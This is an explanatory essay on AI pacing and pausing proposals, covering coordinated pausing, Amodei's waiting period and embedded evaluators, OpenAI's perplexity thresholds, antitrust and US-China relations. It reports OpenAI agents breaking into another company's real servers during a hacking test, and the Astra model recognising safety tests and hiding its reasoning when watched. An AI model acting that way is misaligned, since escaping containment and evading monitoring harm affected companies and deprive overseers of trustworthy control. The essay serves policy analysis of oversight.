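A shared minimum standard is the easiest to agree on, but it mostly slows down companies with poor security. A pause triggered by a test result works only if someone has written the right test. A speed limit also gives people time to discover dangers nobody has thought to test for, but it delays useful models along with dangerous ones.

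### When one model fails, everyone stops

The most detailed plan for a triggered pause dates from 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
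3. The other developers receive a warning and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and makes it safer, while the others take matching precautions.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold harder to meet than the one that triggered the pause.

Developers taking part couldn't publish the weights of their frontier models, as Moonshot does now, because they couldn't restrict access to them later.

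The plan has four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
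| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least. They find the mutual auditor especially promising because it would apply the same tests to every developer and seems more achievable than a new law. They doubt that developers would sign a binding contract to pause, and a developer that did sign could still break the contract and pay the penalty. If developers used different auditors, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

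The warning to other developers might have led to a shared pause after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. That pause would probably have covered the right companies, since models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked real systems. Instead, OpenAI paused alone while its rivals kept releasing models.

But the plan doesn't specify what counts as failing a test or which models count as "similar". Alaga and Schuett wanted pauses to be rare. If every model that could break into a company network had triggered one, the industry might have spent much of 2026 paused, and developers would have had a strong reason to leave the plan. A threshold high enough to avoid this might not have triggered a pause after the July breach, because OpenAI's models got out during a test of their hacking abilities, before anyone had a result.

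### Amodei's three steps and five principles

The idea of a speed limit became prominent on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face breach and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. After the breach, Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over computers across the whole internet.

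Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this prediction, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards. Both points are fair, but the models broke into another company's real servers, so the breach is still good evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents during a test.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

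1. Every frontier company lets in *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
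3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the other side complies.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind quickly expressed support but committed to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised to let in embedded evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right".

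On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, give similar summaries:

1. Developers assess a frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine the model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
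3. Every frontier company has embedded evaluators, whom the government employs or licenses.
4. Developers wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds, and developers may not go beyond them without matching safeguards.

The waiting period is the new idea. If a company finished a much better model on 1 March, a 90-day wait would stop its researchers from using it to design or program the next one until 30 May. They could still use older models, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security research. If the company produced such a model every 90 days, its researchers would always build the next model with help from the previous generation rather than the newest one. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much weaker.

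A developer could get around the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last, though measuring each model against the best one from a year earlier would help. If the new model is on sale during the wait, a foreign developer could also buy access and use it to build its own. The law could restrict who can buy access, but it's hard to see how the seller could reliably identify the foreign developer.

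In September, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving their models. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh notes that the thresholds and the power to block training together come close to a licence to train. This goes further than the aircraft-style approval of finished models that Amodei discussed in June, because the agency could stop a model before it existed, even without imminent danger.

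Others think the proposal is too weak. Representative Casar responded by calling again for a ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi asks whether Amodei would still think a stop undesirable if every relevant company and country took part.

### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and want developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. OpenAI says shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. Parekh points out that the proposal has no waiting period, no enforcement and no stated role for government.

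OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If the correct tokens in a text had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it tends to fall smoothly as models improve, while success rates on hacking tests can jump from 0% to 100%.

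Comparing companies is harder because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the word "unlocked" a probability of 1/64. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 64. If the other splits it into two tokens, its perplexity is only 8, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring perplexity per character would solve this, but the companies would also have to use the same text, which none of them had trained on.

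OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Because of the second weakness, a company could make its model much more dangerous without passing the threshold. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published.

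The proposal for the first threshold is better. To pass it, developers would mainly have to show that they can monitor their models reliably. OpenAI might have trouble showing this. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though testers couldn't tell whether it was safe.

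### The common standards that already exist

Several shared minimum standards already exist, but none limits speed. The sixteen companies that promised safety policies at the 2024 Seoul summit, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. The promise is still voluntary, and companies have kept it unevenly. Amazon, Naver and xAI signed, but in its 2025 comparison, METR found no conditions for halting development in their policies.

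California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't require approval before release. Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, and thezvi takes this as a sign that companies may submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another "for real". New York has a similar law. President Trump signed an order in 2025 to curtail state AI laws, but according to Parekh, states have kept passing them.

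The newest common standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. It asks companies to have four layers of protection: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court.

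| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who takes part | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Sixteen companies at first | Nobody in particular | None |
| SB 53 | Law in California | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Auditors working with the companies | None |
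| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Frontier developers | An agency, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Blocked training or release |
| OpenAI's standards | Proposal | Leading developers | Not stated | Not stated |

### Membership, verification and penalties

A common rule protects cautious companies from losing customers only if it binds their main competitors. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the Accord. Their decision matters less for a set of promises about audits than it would for a speed limit, because a company not bound by a speed limit could win customers from all those that were. A law has a clear advantage here because it doesn't depend on companies volunteering.

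Members also have to be able to check on each other. Satellites could count missiles during the Cold War, but underground nuclear explosions were hard to detect from a distance, which is partly why the 1963 test ban left them out. The New Indian Express objects that nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its computers are training a new model or answering users' questions. Any speed limit therefore depends heavily on the embedded evaluators, because someone has to check from inside.

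Six METR researchers have had almost the same access as Anthropic employees since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic deserves credit for going first, but as thezvi noted, neither it nor OpenAI has fully delivered the access it promised. Six people also can't follow everything at a company that constantly trains and tests models. They would need automatic records of which models staff used and for what, and the freedom to choose which records to read.

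Evaluators could check a waiting period more easily than a limit on the rate of progress. They could tell from a usage record whether anyone used the new model to write training code during the wait, but not how fast the technology is improving. METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, is much too wide a range to base a fine on.

The evaluators also have to be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that depends on a company's money has a reason to soften its criticism, though these ties don't show that anyone has hidden a problem. Under Amodei's proposal, the government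 would employ or license the evaluators, as it does with the supervisors who work inside banks. An even better arrangement would be for every developer to pay into a common fund and for the government to assign the evaluators.

Penalties are the weakest part of the existing standards. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A company that breaks a voluntary promise mainly risks its reputation. Blocking a training run would hurt a company much more, and the company couldn't pay a fine and go ahead anyway.

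### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay the launch of better products looks much like an agreement to limit production. Good intentions are a poor defence, as an engineering society found in 1978 when the Supreme Court rejected its argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work.

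Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits on speed (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

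The claim looks weak, because praising the same essay is different from agreeing to slow down, and Anthropic released a new model four days after the suit. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage private talks about release dates.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for much of the useful cooperation between companies. For example, regulators could say that companies may share test results and incident reports but may not discuss prices or launch dates.

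A triggered pause is harder to defend under antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could avoid the problem by each signing a separate agreement with the same third party, but they stress that they aren't antitrust experts. American courts have sometimes treated separate deals through one intermediary as a single conspiracy, as they did with Apple and five e-book publishers. A law requiring the pause would be much safer for the companies, because each would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

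### Resistance in Washington and criticism from Beijing

The main obstacle to such a law is the US government. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's September essay. The Accord followed two weeks later, but it leaves the companies in charge and only says that turning its steps into law "may make sense" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

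Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a bill, but Trump can veto it. States may therefore act first. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he intends his principles to apply to state laws too.

China's government has also been critical. Hot Air reports that a foreign ministry spokesman responded to the September essay by warning against "fearmongering", and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The essay gave China a reason for suspicion, because it proposed a joint slowdown while asking the United States to tighten controls on the chips China can buy.

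The two governments have nevertheless started talking. In September they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump said after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The incident channel could help after another escape like the one in July, but nothing announced so far limits how fast either country develops AI.

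### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Many critics think Amodei is asking for rules that would help Anthropic. Il Foglio calls this "raising rivals' costs", in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the government to impose it on everyone else. It compares Amodei to the "bootleggers and Baptists" who both supported bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold it illegally. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it down.

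This objection is serious because the burden is large. Accenture's contract costs Anthropic $200 million a year, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue would have to spend 40% of it to match that. Hot Air also prints a complaint about Anthropic's sample legislation, which reportedly defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Today's leading models take about 10²⁷, so the definition would cover models trained with a hundredth as much computing power.

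Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. Anthropic's June framework supports his reply, because it has the same computing threshold but also exempts developers with low AI revenue and research spending. The criticism would be fair for a bill that kept the threshold but dropped the exemption. Amodei also opposes protecting companies from lawsuits when they comply with the new rules, which suggests that he isn't only trying to protect his company.

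The effect on competition also depends on how the limit is designed. A simple ceiling on capability would hurt the leader most, since it would have to stop while the others caught up. That could make the race more dangerous when the ceiling was lifted, because in the race model, teams take fewer precautions when they are closer together. Thresholds that companies may pass once they have good enough safeguards avoid some of this, because the first company to develop those safeguards can move ahead.

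### Whether outsiders would overtake

The other common objection is that Chinese companies would carry on while American ones waited. Hot Air calls pacing impossible for this reason, and notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. Raschka calculated that it was about three months behind the best closed models. Two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers, including some from ByteDance and leading Chinese universities, published a road map towards self-improving AI.

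A year-long pause would erase a three-month lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace. A 90-day wait would shorten the lead much less, because it restricts one use of the newest model and ordinary research continues. Chinese developers also learn partly from American models, so slower American progress might slow them down too. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls, and thezvi thinks it is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But the less a rule shortens the American lead, the less extra time it probably provides for safety research, which complicates the case for pacing.

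In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend preparing now with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. That makes sense for evaluators and verification methods, which take time to develop and would be useful under almost any later agreement.

An agreement that included China would remove the objection. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two countries choose between racing and pausing. Depending on how each country sees the risks and rewards, there are four possible outcomes:

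- Both pause.
- Both race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it.

In this model, the country that is behind stops racing when it believes a catastrophe would be more harmful than it had thought, and cutting off its chips doesn't have the same effect. China's AI safety framework already warns that AI is starting to speed up its own improvement. If the model is right, sharing detailed evidence from incidents like the Hugging Face breach may do more to bring China into an agreement than further export controls.
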